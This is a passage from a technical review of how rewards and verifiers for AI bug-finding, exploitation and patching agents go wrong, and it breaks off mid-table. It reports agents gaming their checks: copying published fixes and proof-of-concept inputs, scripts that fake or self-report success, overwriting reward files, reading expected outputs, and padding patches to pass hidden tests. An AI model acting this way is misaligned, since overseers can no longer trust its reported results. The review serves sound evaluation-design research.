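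Lee and colleagues tried to improve the simple rule by also testing PoCs on the latest version. A PoC now passed if it crashed the vulnerable version and ran cleanly on either the fixed version or the latest one. This rule produced 61 false positives, about twice as many as the strict rule, probably because the latest version contains many more unrelated changes, any of which can make an unrelated crash disappear. In one V8 task, GPT-5.5's script reached a point in the program that execution should never reach, instead of triggering the memory error the task required. The fixed version failed in the same way, but the latest version ran cleanly, so the extended rule would have accepted the script.

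The share of hacked solutions again depends on the agent. Under the strict rule, 6 of the 17 V8 solutions credited to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were wrong, compared with none of GPT-5.5's 18. Opus submitted 927 candidates on V8 and GPT-5.5 submitted 100. Each extra candidate is another chance to hit a different bug that happened to be fixed in the patch period, so repeated attempts can raise the number of tasks an agent passes with the wrong crash.

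A PoC may also trigger the right bug under the wrong conditions. Many of the kernel vulnerabilities matter because an ordinary user can exploit them. When Lee and colleagues first ran every PoC with full administrator rights, GPT-5.5 solved 73 of these tasks, but 49 of the 73 failed when rerun as an ordinary user. The grader now runs each PoC with the rights its task assumes, and GPT-5.5 solved 78 of those 98 tasks in the final runs. A single run was still enough to check the stricter requirement.

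In earlier runs with internet access, agents opened the developers' fix for one vulnerability and downloaded a finished PoC for another. A copied PoC demonstrates the bug just as well as an original one, but it doesn't show whether the agent can find the bug itself. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the Linux runs offline.

### PoCs that report their own success

In CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro, the grader decides whether a run counts as a crash. Many published PoCs instead come with a script that performs the attack and prints whether it succeeded. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) examined 102 such cases from a benchmark that came from research on using language models to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Chen ran the scripts and, where possible, reran them on a patched version of the software.

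In 17 of the 30 cases that yielded a verdict on the patched version, the script had reported triggering the vulnerability. In 11 of those 17, the claimed signal also appeared on the patched version, so it was not evidence of the named bug. The scripts also failed to report four of the ten signals that did disappear after the patch.

Some scripts produced the crash themselves. One was meant to show a flaw in how OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, handles a malformed message. Instead, it called an internal function with an empty pointer, which crashes any version of the library. A comment in the code said this was to "simulate" the vulnerability. Another script printed its success message without checking anything. A third exploited the well-known Log4j vulnerability and ran a command, but reported failure because it looked for a file that the command never created.

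CyberGym prevents the OpenSSL trick because the agent supplies only a file, and the code that reads it stays the same. When the agent also writes the code that calls the library, it can cause a crash that no attacker could cause through the library's normal use. Even then, the twin-build check would catch this particular trick because the patched library would crash too.

Chen's 11 of 17 may be too high, because some of the supposedly patched versions came from old package sources that never received the fix. Even a correct PoC would still succeed on those versions. Chen avoided this problem in a second test by replacing the attack with harmless input. The signal still appeared in seven of the 16 cases where this comparison made sense and ran to completion. All the cases come from a single benchmark, so neither figure estimates how often such scripts fail elsewhere.

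### What the errors mean for training

Developers already use the twin-build check to choose training data. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt vulnerability tasks, kept the attempts whose final answers passed verification, and fine-tuned a version of Qwen 3.5 on them. Its score on CyberGym rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. They argue that the check "rules out inputs that crash for incidental reasons", but the HarfBuzz case is a counterexample. The same kind of check selected the data and measured the improvement, so a tendency to trigger the wrong bug could raise the score unnoticed.

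CyberGym's main error depends on what its score is meant to measure. If the agent must find the bug behind the original crash report, the main error is accepting the wrong bug, with 89 false positives against 20 false negatives. If any bug that fits the description counts, some of the 89 become correct answers. If all 28 wrong-bug passes on tasks with a mismatched description and patch fit the description, false positives would fall from 6.9% to 4.7% of accepted PoCs. If the agent only has to trigger a memory error in the vulnerable program, as in a hunt with no named bug, almost all accepted PoCs are correct, since only 10 of the 1,286 lacked a valid sanitizer report.

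The strict rule in SEC-bench Pro rejects correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones, with 204 false negatives and 29 false positives. A rejected PoC can be more useful than an accepted one, because a PoC that crashes the patched program may have exposed an incomplete fix or an unknown bug. *CyberGym* reports that its benchmark led to the discovery of 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

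CyberGym's false positives probably spread less easily in training than the lists of train names did, because a crash in HarfBuzz's font code earns credit only on tasks where the two builds happen to differ in that code. No one has yet measured the share of false positives over a training run that uses this check as its reward.

The 6.9% matches the share of wrong fixes that a model reviewer found in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training patches, though the two audits used different methods. A wrong fix leaves the reported bug in the software even though the tests pass, whereas a PoC for the wrong bug still gives the developers an input that crashes the old version of their program. The only problem with that PoC is that someone else's patch has already fixed the bug it triggers.

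## Open-ended bug hunts, where any crash may count

GLM-5.3's HarfBuzz font was a wrong answer only because the CyberGym task required a different bug. Developers looking for bugs in their own software often have no particular one in mind. They want to find every memory error they can, so a crash by an unexpected route is as welcome as any other.

In an open-ended bug hunt, the verifier can accept any crash. It will make some mistakes, such as accepting a sanitizer's false alarm or a timeout, but most of the crashes it accepts will be real. Its usual failure is to accept a real crash that has little value, either because the agent has already reported the bug or because an attacker couldn't use the crash.

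### The easiest bug earns the reward

In the talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026), David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer of the security company Bugcrowd, argues that many tasks assume a program has one vulnerability, when real programs usually have several. The task designer must then either specify which bug to find or accept any bug.

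If a task names the bug, the model doesn't have to search for it. Brumley gives the example of a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program crashed, which points to the faulty function. If that function is short enough to read in one go, the model never has to reason about the rest of the program. He says that Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-contest puzzles, works this way, though the published write-up of his talk notes that Cybench describes only optional guidance. CyberGym's written descriptions of its bugs also narrow the search.

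If any crash counts, the agent has to search for bugs itself, but it can earn the full reward by returning to the same easy one. Brumley says that every leading model does this and that it limits what they can learn. He gives no measurements, and his employer, Bugcrowd, sells training environments to AI companies, so he has a commercial interest in making the older designs look inadequate. The mechanism is still plausible, since 54 of the 55 crashing lengths in the constructed example trigger the same bug.

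Building programs with exactly one bug has proved difficult. Brumley's team won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for automated hacking systems. He says half the programs written for it contained vulnerabilities the organisers did not know about, although DARPA spent $60 million on the contest. In the later AI Cyber Challenge, whose scoring he says he designed, competitors found 18 unintended bugs.

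Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes a practice round of that second contest. The organisers had planted bugs in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and supplied a harness that ran any database query. Theori's agents found planted bugs and many unintended ways to crash the program. Most of the unintended crashes were not security critical, but at least two were, and SQLite's developers fixed them in August 2025. Those two would have earned no reward if only planted bugs counted, and no more than a trivial crash if any crash counted.

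The bugs also differed greatly in difficulty. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, the organisers had hidden a backdoor meant to be hard for automated systems to understand, but Theori's agents triggered it easily. An unplanned integer overflow in the same program took 40 minutes and about $4.25 of model use. In other runs the system had noticed the overflow several times but rarely managed to trigger it. Theori had also run a fuzzer, which generates test inputs automatically, for many hours on many processor cores without finding it. A reward that is the same for every crash gives a model no reason to pursue the overflow rather than the easier backdoor.

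### Scoring a whole audit

Brumley proposes asking the agent to find all the vulnerabilities in a program. The agent may submit many inputs, and the grader runs each one, groups the crashes by bug and compares the result with a reference set, $D^*$. This set starts with the bugs the designer knows and grows whenever a submission proves a new one. The score combines two measures:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{distinct bugs found}}{\text{bugs in } D^*},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{bugs found}}{\text{inputs submitted}}.$$

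Scoring on recall rewards finding more of the bugs, and scoring on precision discourages submitting many inputs that trigger nothing. Brumley says the two can be multiplied but gives no complete formula.

In the write-up's example, the designer knows only bug-a. An agent submits four inputs, of which two trigger bug-a, one triggers bug-b, and one triggers nothing. A plain crash reward would credit three of the four. Under the audit, bug-b joins the reference set, so the agent has found both bugs in the set and recall is 1. Precision is 2/4 if it counts distinct bugs, or 3/4 if it counts every input that triggers a bug.

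The formula alone does not make exploring worthwhile. If precision counts distinct bugs, an agent that submits a single input for bug-a and stops has perfect precision, so it scores at least as well on that measure as the original agent.

| Inputs submitted | Reference set | Recall | Precision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bug-a, bug-a, bug-b, nothing | a, b | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| bug-a | a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
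| bug-a | a, b | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| bug-a, bug-b | a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each agent's reference set contains only the designer's bugs and its own discoveries, the lazy agent scores twice as much as the one that found something new. The advantage disappears once the grader adds bug-b to the reference set for every agent. The example is extreme because the lazy agent had found every known bug. An agent that has found two of five known bugs and then finds a new one raises its recall from 2/5 to 3/6, even though the new bug also enlarges the set.

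The audit also has the same problem as a test suite. "This agent found every bug" is a universal claim, but $D^*$ contains only the bugs that someone has already found. An agent can reach a recall of 1 on a program that still has undiscovered bugs, much as a wrong program can pass every listed test. The reward for each crash still depends on a witness, but the reward for thoroughness depends on how complete $D^*$ is.

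### When two crashes are one bug

To count distinct bugs, the grader has to decide which crashes come from the same bug. Brumley's grader compares stack traces, as Microsoft and Apple do when they sort users' crash reports. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a procedure in detail in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*. Their agents audit open-source C and C++ programs, write inputs by hand and submit them to a server, which runs each input on a build with sanitizers. Sanitizer reports, segmentation faults and aborts count as crashes, but timeouts and memory leaks do not.

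The *crash signature* consists of the sanitizer that reported the error, the type of crash and the top three functions in the stack trace. Before comparing traces, the server removes functions that belong to the sanitizer or the C library, along with details such as memory addresses that vary between builds. The agent sees only whether an input caused a crash and how many distinct signatures the session has produced so far. After the session, a separate program reruns every saved input, and the score is the number of distinct signatures among those that crash again. Failed submissions take time but carry no other penalty.

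Zhang and colleagues call this count a proxy for the number of vulnerabilities, and it can be too high or too low. In the constructed example, bugs A and B write beyond opposite ends of one buffer. If the buffer is on the heap (memory the program requests while running), AddressSanitizer reports both errors as a heap-buffer-overflow in the same function. Unless the signature includes line numbers, the two bugs count as one. An agent that found bug B after bug A would not raise the count, and under this experiment's instructions it should treat such a crash as a duplicate and move on.

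One bug can also count as several. If five parsers call a helper function that lacks a size check, five inputs can trigger crashes in that function through different callers and produce five signatures. Reaching an old fault through a new caller is usually easier than finding a new fault. This method would also work on many programs, so training on this count could spread it, as it spread the lists of train names.

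### What a crash is worth

Even a perfect count of distinct bugs gives every bug equal weight. Shakevsky and colleagues measured how many crashes they could turn into attacks. Their system scanned 50 widely used projects, flagged 17,574 suspicious places in the code, and produced 1,212 inputs or scripts that a crash oracle accepted. A further check ran an attack on a deployed copy of the software and confirmed that 510 of them gave an attacker some capability, such as reading files or taking down a service.

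The proportion varied widely between projects. Only 3 of 180 crashes in the FreeBSD operating system passed the further check, compared with 49 of 56 in vLLM, a program that serves language models. The other crashes may still be harmful, because, as Shakevsky and colleagues point out, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed. They manually reviewed only 100 of the findings.

Another approach is to measure how far an agent gets after the crash. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives agents 41 known bugs in Chrome's V8 engine, along with the patch for each. V8 confines JavaScript objects to a region of memory called the heap sandbox, so corrupting memory inside it does not give an attacker access to the rest of the process. The benchmark records 16 capabilities in five tiers, which range from reaching the faulty code and triggering the bug, to controlling memory inside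 the sandbox and then outside it, to running arbitrary code.

The grader tests each capability separately. To check whether an agent can read memory at any address, for example, it puts a random number outside the sandbox, gives the agent's code the address and checks whether the code returns the number. The number changes every time, so the agent cannot hard-code it.

According to Brumley's talk, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview each triggered 39 of the 41 bugs. Models such as Kimi and Gemini triggered about half and never reached code execution. The two strongest models would learn almost nothing from a crash reward on these tasks, because nearly all their attempts would pass and GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts.

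How often the two took full control is much less certain, because Brumley's accounts differ between the talk, the benchmark paper and an article he wrote for Bugcrowd when the benchmark launched. Anthropic also published figures in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

| Account | Mythos Preview: bugs with code execution | GPT-5.5: bugs with code execution |
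|---|---|---|
| Lee and Brumley, 15 May 2026 | 18 of 41 | 1 of 41, using OpenAI's own agent software |
| Bugcrowd article, 19 May 2026 | not given | 2 of 41 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 22 May 2026 | 21 of 41, over two versions of the test | not named |
| Brumley's talk, 2026 | 30 of 41 | 68% |

The paper and the article also differ on how often GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, with the paper reporting one bug and the article about half of the bugs. The write-up of the talk could not explain why the code-execution figures differ, and the benchmark's public leaderboard mixes runs with different budgets and agent software. The May figures suggest a wide gap between triggering a bug and taking control, particularly for GPT-5.5, while those from the talk suggest a much smaller gap for both leading models.

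Agents also switch to easier bugs when the task is to take control of the target. Cheng and colleagues report results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. The agent receives an input that triggers the named bug and must use that bug to run code on the target and retrieve a secret. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times, but only 157 of these successes used the named bug, according to a model that judged the attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 36 and 15. In an open-ended hunt, the successes that used other bugs would also be correct, and much more valuable than a repeated shallow crash, because each gave the agent control of the target.

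### Bugs that never crash

A crash reward also misses whole classes of vulnerability. Shakevsky and colleagues cite the login flaw in telnetd and list the ten types of weakness that attackers exploited most in 2025, according to a US government catalogue. Only three of the ten (use of freed memory, out-of-bounds writes and heap overflows) are memory errors that a sanitizer would normally report. The other seven include missing login checks and flaws that let an attacker run system commands. A model rewarded only for sanitizer crashes would get no reward for finding these seven, so training would steer it away from them.

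A designer can make the program crash on some security bugs that wouldn't otherwise crash it. Shakevsky and colleagues add assertions that stop the program when it breaks a security rule, such as serving a protected page to someone who hasn't logged in. They also test what an attacker can do, which covers more of these bugs than the assertions do. One test places a secret behind the login check and accepts an attack only if it retrieves the secret without logging in.

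Both methods require someone to write each rule, and a badly chosen rule creates false positives, as the assertion in `decode_char` did. Shakevsky and colleagues' system does not yet cover one of the ten types, cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's code runs in a victim's browser.

### When there is nothing to find

If a program has no bugs, the correct answer is to say so, but a crash reward always gives that answer zero. Every honest attempt therefore gets the same reward, so under GRPO the program has no effect on training and the model never learns from it that stopping was right.

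When a program has no bugs, a submission can earn reward only through a verifier mistake, such as a sanitizer's false alarm. Every rewarded submission on such a program is therefore a hack, however rare the mistakes are. GRPO would strongly reinforce even a single such success, as it does a lone special-cased patch on an unfair repository test.

Most designers avoid programs with no known bug. Glazunov and Brand noted in 2024 that isolated hacking challenges always contain a bug, unlike the code examined in real security research. Brumley wants designers to reproduce at least one flaw before they use a program, because otherwise they can't tell whether the task is a waste of time. He also observes that an instruction to "find a bug" reveals that there is one, and that models trained this way learn to look for only one. His audit task therefore doesn't say how many bugs there are, so there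 could be none. But if every training program has at least one, "none" is never the right answer, and training won't teach a model to give it. When asked to audit sound code, such a model would probably keep searching until its budget ran out, or report something doubtful.

Rewarding clean reports creates a different problem, because the grader would have to know that the program has no bugs. Suppose 100 programs have no known bugs, but half of them contain one, and an agent finds it half of the time. The agent submits 25 crashes and 75 clean reports, and 25 of the clean reports are wrong. If a crash and an unrefuted clean report earn the same reward, the agent earns 100 rewards, the same as an agent that declares every program clean without looking. Crashes would have to earn a larger reward to make searching worthwhile, and a third of the searching agent's clean reports would still be rewarded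 despite being wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment measured part of what happens when agents examine sound code. They inserted *decoys*, code paths that resemble known vulnerabilities but that no input can reach, into real programs. One type of decoy runs only if an input $x$ satisfies

$$x^2 \equiv A \pmod{N},$$

where $N$ is the product of two large secret primes and $A$ is a number chosen so that no solution exists. Anyone who knows the primes can check this quickly. An agent that sees only $N$ and $A$ faces a problem that mathematicians believe to be intractable.

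Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight models audit 70 program versions from 33 projects, with and without five decoys in each, for up to three hours per run. With decoys, the models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer distinct crashes and spent 30.6% to 51.5% of their output tokens on the decoys. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and a language model did much of the labelling behind the token figures. But all five models found fewer crashes with decoys, and those that spent more effort on decoys had larger drops.

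The agents had trouble concluding that there was no bug and moving on. While auditing OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, Qwen3.8-Flash decided early that the inserted checks never let anything through and that it should ignore them. About 190 steps later, it was considering whether they were the intended targets after all. In a separate set of 300 audits, the same model abandoned 63% of its attempts to verify a suspected bug before reaching a conclusion.

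This experiment shows how sound code hinders an agent when there are real bugs elsewhere in the program, but not what an agent does when the whole program is sound, because all 70 versions had a known vulnerability. The instructions let agents stop if they believed no vulnerabilities remained, but only crashes counted towards the score.

Zhang and colleagues also warned Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys. The model then spent less effort on them, but decoys still reduced the number of crashes it found by 37.2% compared with warned runs without decoys. The warning also lowered the number of crashes it found in the original programs, which contained no decoys, so a model that dismisses suspicious code more quickly may also miss more real bugs.

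## MiMo-V2.6: both rewards in one training run

The studies described so far tested crash rewards and test rewards on different models, so many things other than the reward could explain their results. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, used both rewards to train the same models, MiMo-V2.6, which it released in September 2026 (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026). The technical report, *MiMo-V2.6*, describes how Xiaomi built each reward and tried to stop the models from cheating.

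The larger model, Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters, and the smaller, Flash, has 310 billion. At every step of reinforcement learning, the model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each, and GRPO compared the 16 attempts at each task. Coding made up 68% of the training mix and cybersecurity 4%, and the rest covered office work, visual design and other skills. If those percentages are shares of tasks, each step included about 17,000 coding attempts and 1,000 attempts at crashing a program.

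### Checking the tests before training

Many of Xiaomi's repository tasks come from changes that developers published on GitHub. If a change has no adequate issue, a language model writes the task description from the reference patch and must leave out implementation details that would reveal the solution. The risk is that the tests depend on those details, as in the pylint task whose tests import a function that the issue never names.

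Xiaomi removes or revises tests that enforce requirements missing from the description. To find mismatches that are hard to see by reading, a coding agent attempts every task four times. An auditing agent then receives the description, the tests, the reference patch and, for each attempt, the submitted patch, the test output and the full log. It writes down what a correct solution must do, judges the four patches against that, and compares its judgements with the rewards. The tests may be too weak if a patch passed but looks wrong, or too strict if a patch failed but looks right. Xiaomi reviews the tasks where the agent's judgements and the rewards disagree.

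Four ordinary attempts can therefore reveal both kinds of error, whereas Rajan's attacks looked only for wrong patches that pass. But four attempts often miss rare errors. If 5% of attempts produce a wrong patch that passes, four attempts include at least one such patch only 19% of the time, while the 16 attempts in a single training step include at least one 56% of the time. Xiaomi does not say how many tasks the audit flagged or how often the auditor was right.

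Xiaomi also runs the tests on the original code and the reference patch, and keeps a task only if the results stay correct over eight reruns. This catches tests whose results depend on timing or the state of the machine. A suite that wrongly fails the reference patch one time in ten would still pass all eight reruns 43% of the time, but random errors of that size did little harm in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. The reruns cannot detect incorrect behavior that the tests miss every time.

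### A second look at patches that pass

During training, a language model grades the coding attempts again. On most coding tasks it examines all 16 attempts together and ranks the patches that passed the tests. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero before the algorithm computes the advantages, which in this run are

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}.$$

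Suppose eight of the 16 attempts pass, and two of those eight copied their answer. Without the correction, all eight get an advantage of 0.5. With it, the mean reward falls from 8/16 to 6/16, so the six patches that weren't copied get 0.625 and the two copies get −0.375. If the only passing attempt is a copy, every reward becomes zero and the task has no effect on the model. This removes the worst case under GRPO, where a lone hack gets the largest possible advantage.

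A wrong patch that copies nothing fares better. The grader gives each passing patch a quality factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and the new advantage is

$$A'_i = \lambda f_i A_i,\qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_j A_j}{\sum_j f_j A_j},$$

where both sums cover the passing patches. The factor $\lambda$ restores the total that the quality factors took away. With several passing patches, this moves reward from the worse ones to the better ones. With only one, $\lambda f_i = 1$, and the patch keeps its whole advantage however poor the grader considers it. Xiaomi caps $\lambda$, which may take some of the advantage away, but does not give the cap. A lone patch that special-cases an unfair test could therefore still earn close to the full reward.

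Xiaomi tested the ranking by training Flash on code alone with and without it. Without the ranking, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving steadily. Separate audits found that models trained without it increasingly added code for compatibility problems that might not exist, exported many names, suppressed errors and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. These habits would help a model pass hidden tests. For example, exporting several names raises the chance that one matches the name a test imports. Tests that are too narrow may therefore reward padding as well as reject correct work.

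### Matching a crash to its report

The crash tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects and has collected tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. The agent receives the source code, the compiled test harness and a description of one bug, and must write an input that triggers it. The agent can run the harness under a debugger and inspect the program's memory.

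Xiaomi's verifier compares two parts of the resulting sanitizer report with the original report for the bug. The error type must match, and so must the topmost project frame, which is the innermost function in the stack trace that belongs to the project itself. If a program overruns a buffer inside the C library's copying routine, for example, the rule looks at the project function that called the routine. The checked claim for program $P$, error type $\tau$ and function $g$ is

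$$\exists x:\ P \text{ fails on } x \text{ with error type } \tau \text{ in function } g.$$

Xiaomi rejected two alternatives. One was the twin-build check, which it rejected because an incomplete patch causes correct PoCs to fail and unrelated changes between the builds can change the verdict. Ding and Wu documented both problems in CyberGym, and Xiaomi's rule of matching the crash would probably have judged both of their examples correctly. The HarfBuzz font crashed in a different part of the library from the named bug, so the rule would reject it. The rawspeed file crashed where the original report did, so the rule would accept it.

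The other alternative is a language model that judges whether a crash comes from the right bug. Xiaomi objects that such a judge gives different verdicts on the same PoC across runs, but it can still be more accurate than a fixed rule. On SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues' model judge made 17 errors, while their strict twin-build rule made 233. Varying verdicts also tend to do less harm in training than the persistent mistakes a fixed rule can make. A better argument for the rule is that comparing two strings takes almost no computation. A model might also learn to write inputs that persuade a judge, which wouldn't work on a string comparison.

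### Where the matching rule goes wrong

The rule can accept a crash from the wrong bug. If the buffer in the constructed example is on the heap, bugs A and B produce the same error type in the same function, so the rule cannot distinguish them any better than a crash signature can. When bug B is the target, all 55 crashing lengths match its report, although 54 of them trigger bug A.

In a large project, shared code can cause the same problem. Suppose five parsers each omit a length check before calling the same project function to copy the data. All five bugs crash in that function, so the rule cannot distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues' crash signature compares three functions instead of one, which would separate the bugs because their callers differ.

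The rule can also reject an input that triggers the right bug. Suppose a program reads a length from a file and stores it without checking it. One function later uses the length to copy a record, another uses it to compute a checksum, and both run past the end of the buffer. If the original report was for a crash in the copying function, an input that crashes the checksum function first earns no reward, although the same missing check causes both crashes. Bugs involving released memory often behave this way, because the mistake is releasing the memory too early but the crash occurs in whichever function uses it next.

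The table compares the rule with the twin-build check on constructed cases.

| Submission | Correct verdict | Type and function must match | Twin-build check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task names bug B, patch fixes only B, input triggers bug A | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Task names bug B, patch fixes both, input triggers bug A | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Task names bug A, patch allows records up to 210 characters, input has 205 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
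| Task names the unchecked length, patch adds the check, input crashes the checksum function | Accept | Reject | Accept |

Ding and Wu's audit gives a rough idea of how often one bug produces different reports. Of the 1,187 accepted PoCs that they judged to have hit the intended bug, only 782 matched the original report in both error type and the three nearest project functions. A rule requiring both matches would have rejected the other 405, or 34%. Xiaomi's rule should reject fewer because it compares only one function, and Xiaomi's agents know in advance where the crash must occur.

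### What the description gives away

Xiaomi writes each task description from the same sanitizer report that the verifier uses, so the agent learns the exact error type and function. An agent whose input crashes the checksum function can see that the crash is in the wrong place and keep working. Xiaomi says the descriptions in CyberGym are often too broad or wrong.

This also changes what counts as a false positive. An input that triggers bug A fully matches a description of bug B, since both are heap overflows in the same function. That is fine if the author wanted only the crash described, but if the author wanted the model to learn to find bug B, the reward has failed, because the model can earn it without ever trying an empty record.

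Naming the function also means the agent no longer has to work out which of a project's many functions is faulty, the part of the work that Brumley says such tasks leave out. The agent still has to construct an input that reaches the function with the right values, which can be harder. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' runs on the malformed MNG image, the models almost always identified the faulty function but often failed to write a working file.

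Xiaomi's scores show much larger gains on reproducing crashes than on turning them into attacks.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, corrected by Xiaomi | Triggering a described bug | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Triggering a bug in a large target | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench | Progress from a crash to full control | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
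| ExploitGym | Taking control of the target | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

The CyberGym scores are not comparable with those of other developers, because Xiaomi changed the benchmark using the same method it had used for its training tasks. Flash matches Pro on CyberGym but falls well behind on the other three benchmarks. The gains also can't be attributed to the crash reward alone, because the models learned from example solutions and went through further training after reinforcement learning.

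A smaller experiment separates the two rewards better. Xiaomi fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on text that MiMo had generated, then used GRPO to train separate copies, each on one kind of task. About 1,000 crash tasks raised the model's score on Xiaomi's own crash benchmark from 31.3 to 47.0. About 3,000 repository tasks raised its score on Xiaomi's coding benchmark from 51.6 to 59.9, and on SWE-bench Verified from 61.1 to 66.2. The crash benchmark has the same distribution of tasks as the training set. If the matching rule accepts the wrong bug in training, it probably does so in the evaluation too, and finding the wrong bug would raise the score.

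### Copied answers

Some hacks, such as looking up the developers' published fix, would work equally well against a test suite or a crash oracle. Xiaomi gives examples from repository repair. One agent working on a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, installed a newer release and read its source. Another downloaded the current version of an astropy file, and a third copied the whole current Matplotlib repository. An agent working on Django read the change history attached to the bug's ticket.

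The resulting patches may be entirely correct. In that case the tests correctly accept them, and even a proof that a patch works on every input would not reveal the hack. The author wanted evidence that the agent could derive the repair from the bug report and the old code, but did not get it, because a verifier that examines only the patch cannot check how the agent obtained it.

The same applies to a crashing input, such as the finished PoC that an agent downloaded on SEC-bench Pro. An input may even be easier to copy than a patch, because it is a single file that works unchanged on the same version of the program.

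Designers of crash tasks take precautions against this. In *CYBERBINGYM*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give agents the compiled vulnerable and patched versions of a program, without source code, and ask them to trigger the bug and then exploit it. They remove existing PoCs, fuzzing inputs, crash reports and build logs, and restrict internet access to a few services. They also read the record of the agent's actions before crediting an exploit. Agents are allowed to study the fix here because the patched version is part of the task. On 20 tasks, having the patched version raised the number of successful exploits from two to five. An agent on a crash task therefore has a reason to look for the fix even when it cannot find a ready-made input.

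Models copy answers often enough to distort evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, describes tests by Scale AI in which models searched the internet for benchmark answers. Blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%.

### Attacks on the grader

An agent can also attack the grader directly. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built a benchmark of long programming projects and tried to break their own verifiers before releasing it. In one early version, a background process overwrote the file that held the reward, and the step passed. In another, a submitted program opened the file of expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases. A third attack hid a copy of the official tool, which the agent was supposed to write itself, in a compressed file and ran it through a thin wrapper. Zeng and colleagues now run submitted code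 without the permissions it would need to read the answers or change the reward, and they scan compressed files for official code.

These attacks rely on the grader running code that the agent wrote. A crash task like Xiaomi's accepts only an input file, which blocks the most direct attack. But the program that reads the file is vulnerable by design, and a skilled agent might use the bug to run its own code on the grading machine. Wijayadi and colleagues warn that an agent can also use the skills it applies to its target to attack the evaluation. A sanitizer makes such an exploit difficult because it stops the program at the first memory error it detects.

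A fake sanitizer report placed in the input could also pass a text match, because some programs print part of a malformed file in their error messages. This would work only if the grader read the program's messages and the sanitizer's report from the same place. Xiaomi does not describe how it separates them, and no one has reported a model using this trick.

### How much hacking Xiaomi found

Early experiments had shown that the models tended to hack, so before reinforcement learning Xiaomi trained them on examples in which MiMo recognises its own hack, corrects its reasoning and continues honestly. It then cleaned the coding environments, deleting leftover build files, cached copies of solutions and all Git history after the task's starting point. It also blocked access to websites where agents could find the published fixes.

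Another agent then searched the cleaned environments for exploits. It found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training, and each round of repairs exposed more. Xiaomi stopped when the agent could find no successful exploit in any environment. Some exploits could still have remained, and a model in training makes about 25,000 more attempts at every step, so Xiaomi continued to audit attempts throughout the run.

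Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, or about 500 per step, throughout training for both models. If half of all attempts passed and every hack was among them, hacks would make up as much as 4% of accepted submissions. The 2% figure includes only the hacks that auditors detected, mostly copied answers. It is not comparable with the 15% of rewarded programs in Zhang's experiment that failed the extra tests, because those programs copied nothing and a wrong patch of that kind would probably not count as a hack here.

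Xiaomi publishes no comparable figure for crash tasks. Its examples of hacking all come from repository repair, and the grader that cancels rewards for copied answers handles only coding tasks. A combined count could hide a serious problem because crash tasks were a small part of the run. If half of all crash attempts had used copied inputs, they would have made up only 2% of the total. Xiaomi also doesn't report how often its matching rule accepted the wrong bug or rejected the right one. It has released about 3,000 of the repository tasks and 1,000 of the crash tasks with their verifiers, so other researchers could train one model on both and count each verifier's errors.

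## Security patches judged by a crash that stops

In Xiaomi's crash tasks, the model writes an input and the program stays the same. In vulnerability repair, the model receives a vulnerable program, usually with a known crashing input or a report of the crash, and writes a patch. The simplest verifier builds the patched program, runs the known input under the same sanitizer, and rewards the model if the crash no longer happens.

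Let $P_\pi$ be the program with patch $\pi$, and $x_0$ the known input. The checked claim is that $P_\pi$ does not fail on $x_0$. The intended claim is

$$\forall x:\ P_\pi(x) = S(x),$$

which rules out crashes on every input and also requires the program to keep doing its job. A run without a crash is therefore a test suite with one test.

CyberGym's twin-build check and this repair check both run a file on the vulnerable build $V$ and the fixed build $F$, using the same sanitizer and the same rule for comparing the builds. On CyberGym, the developers supply $F$ and the agent writes the file, so a false positive is a file that triggers the wrong bug. In repair, the file is given and the agent writes $F$, so a false positive is a program that avoids one crash but is still broken. The hacks differ because the CyberGym agent is proving an existential claim, that some input triggers the bug,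 while the repair agent is proving a universal one, that the program is correct on every input.

### Five patches for one overflow

Suppose the function from the constructed example has only bug A, so it overflows its buffer on any record longer than 201 characters. The known crashing record has 230. Each patch in the table adds one check at the start of the function.

| Patch | Record of 230 characters | Lengths that still crash | Valid lengths handled wrongly |
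|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse length 230 only | No crash | 53 | 0 |
| Refuse lengths above 229 | No crash | 28 | 0 |
| Refuse every record | No crash | 0 | 202 |
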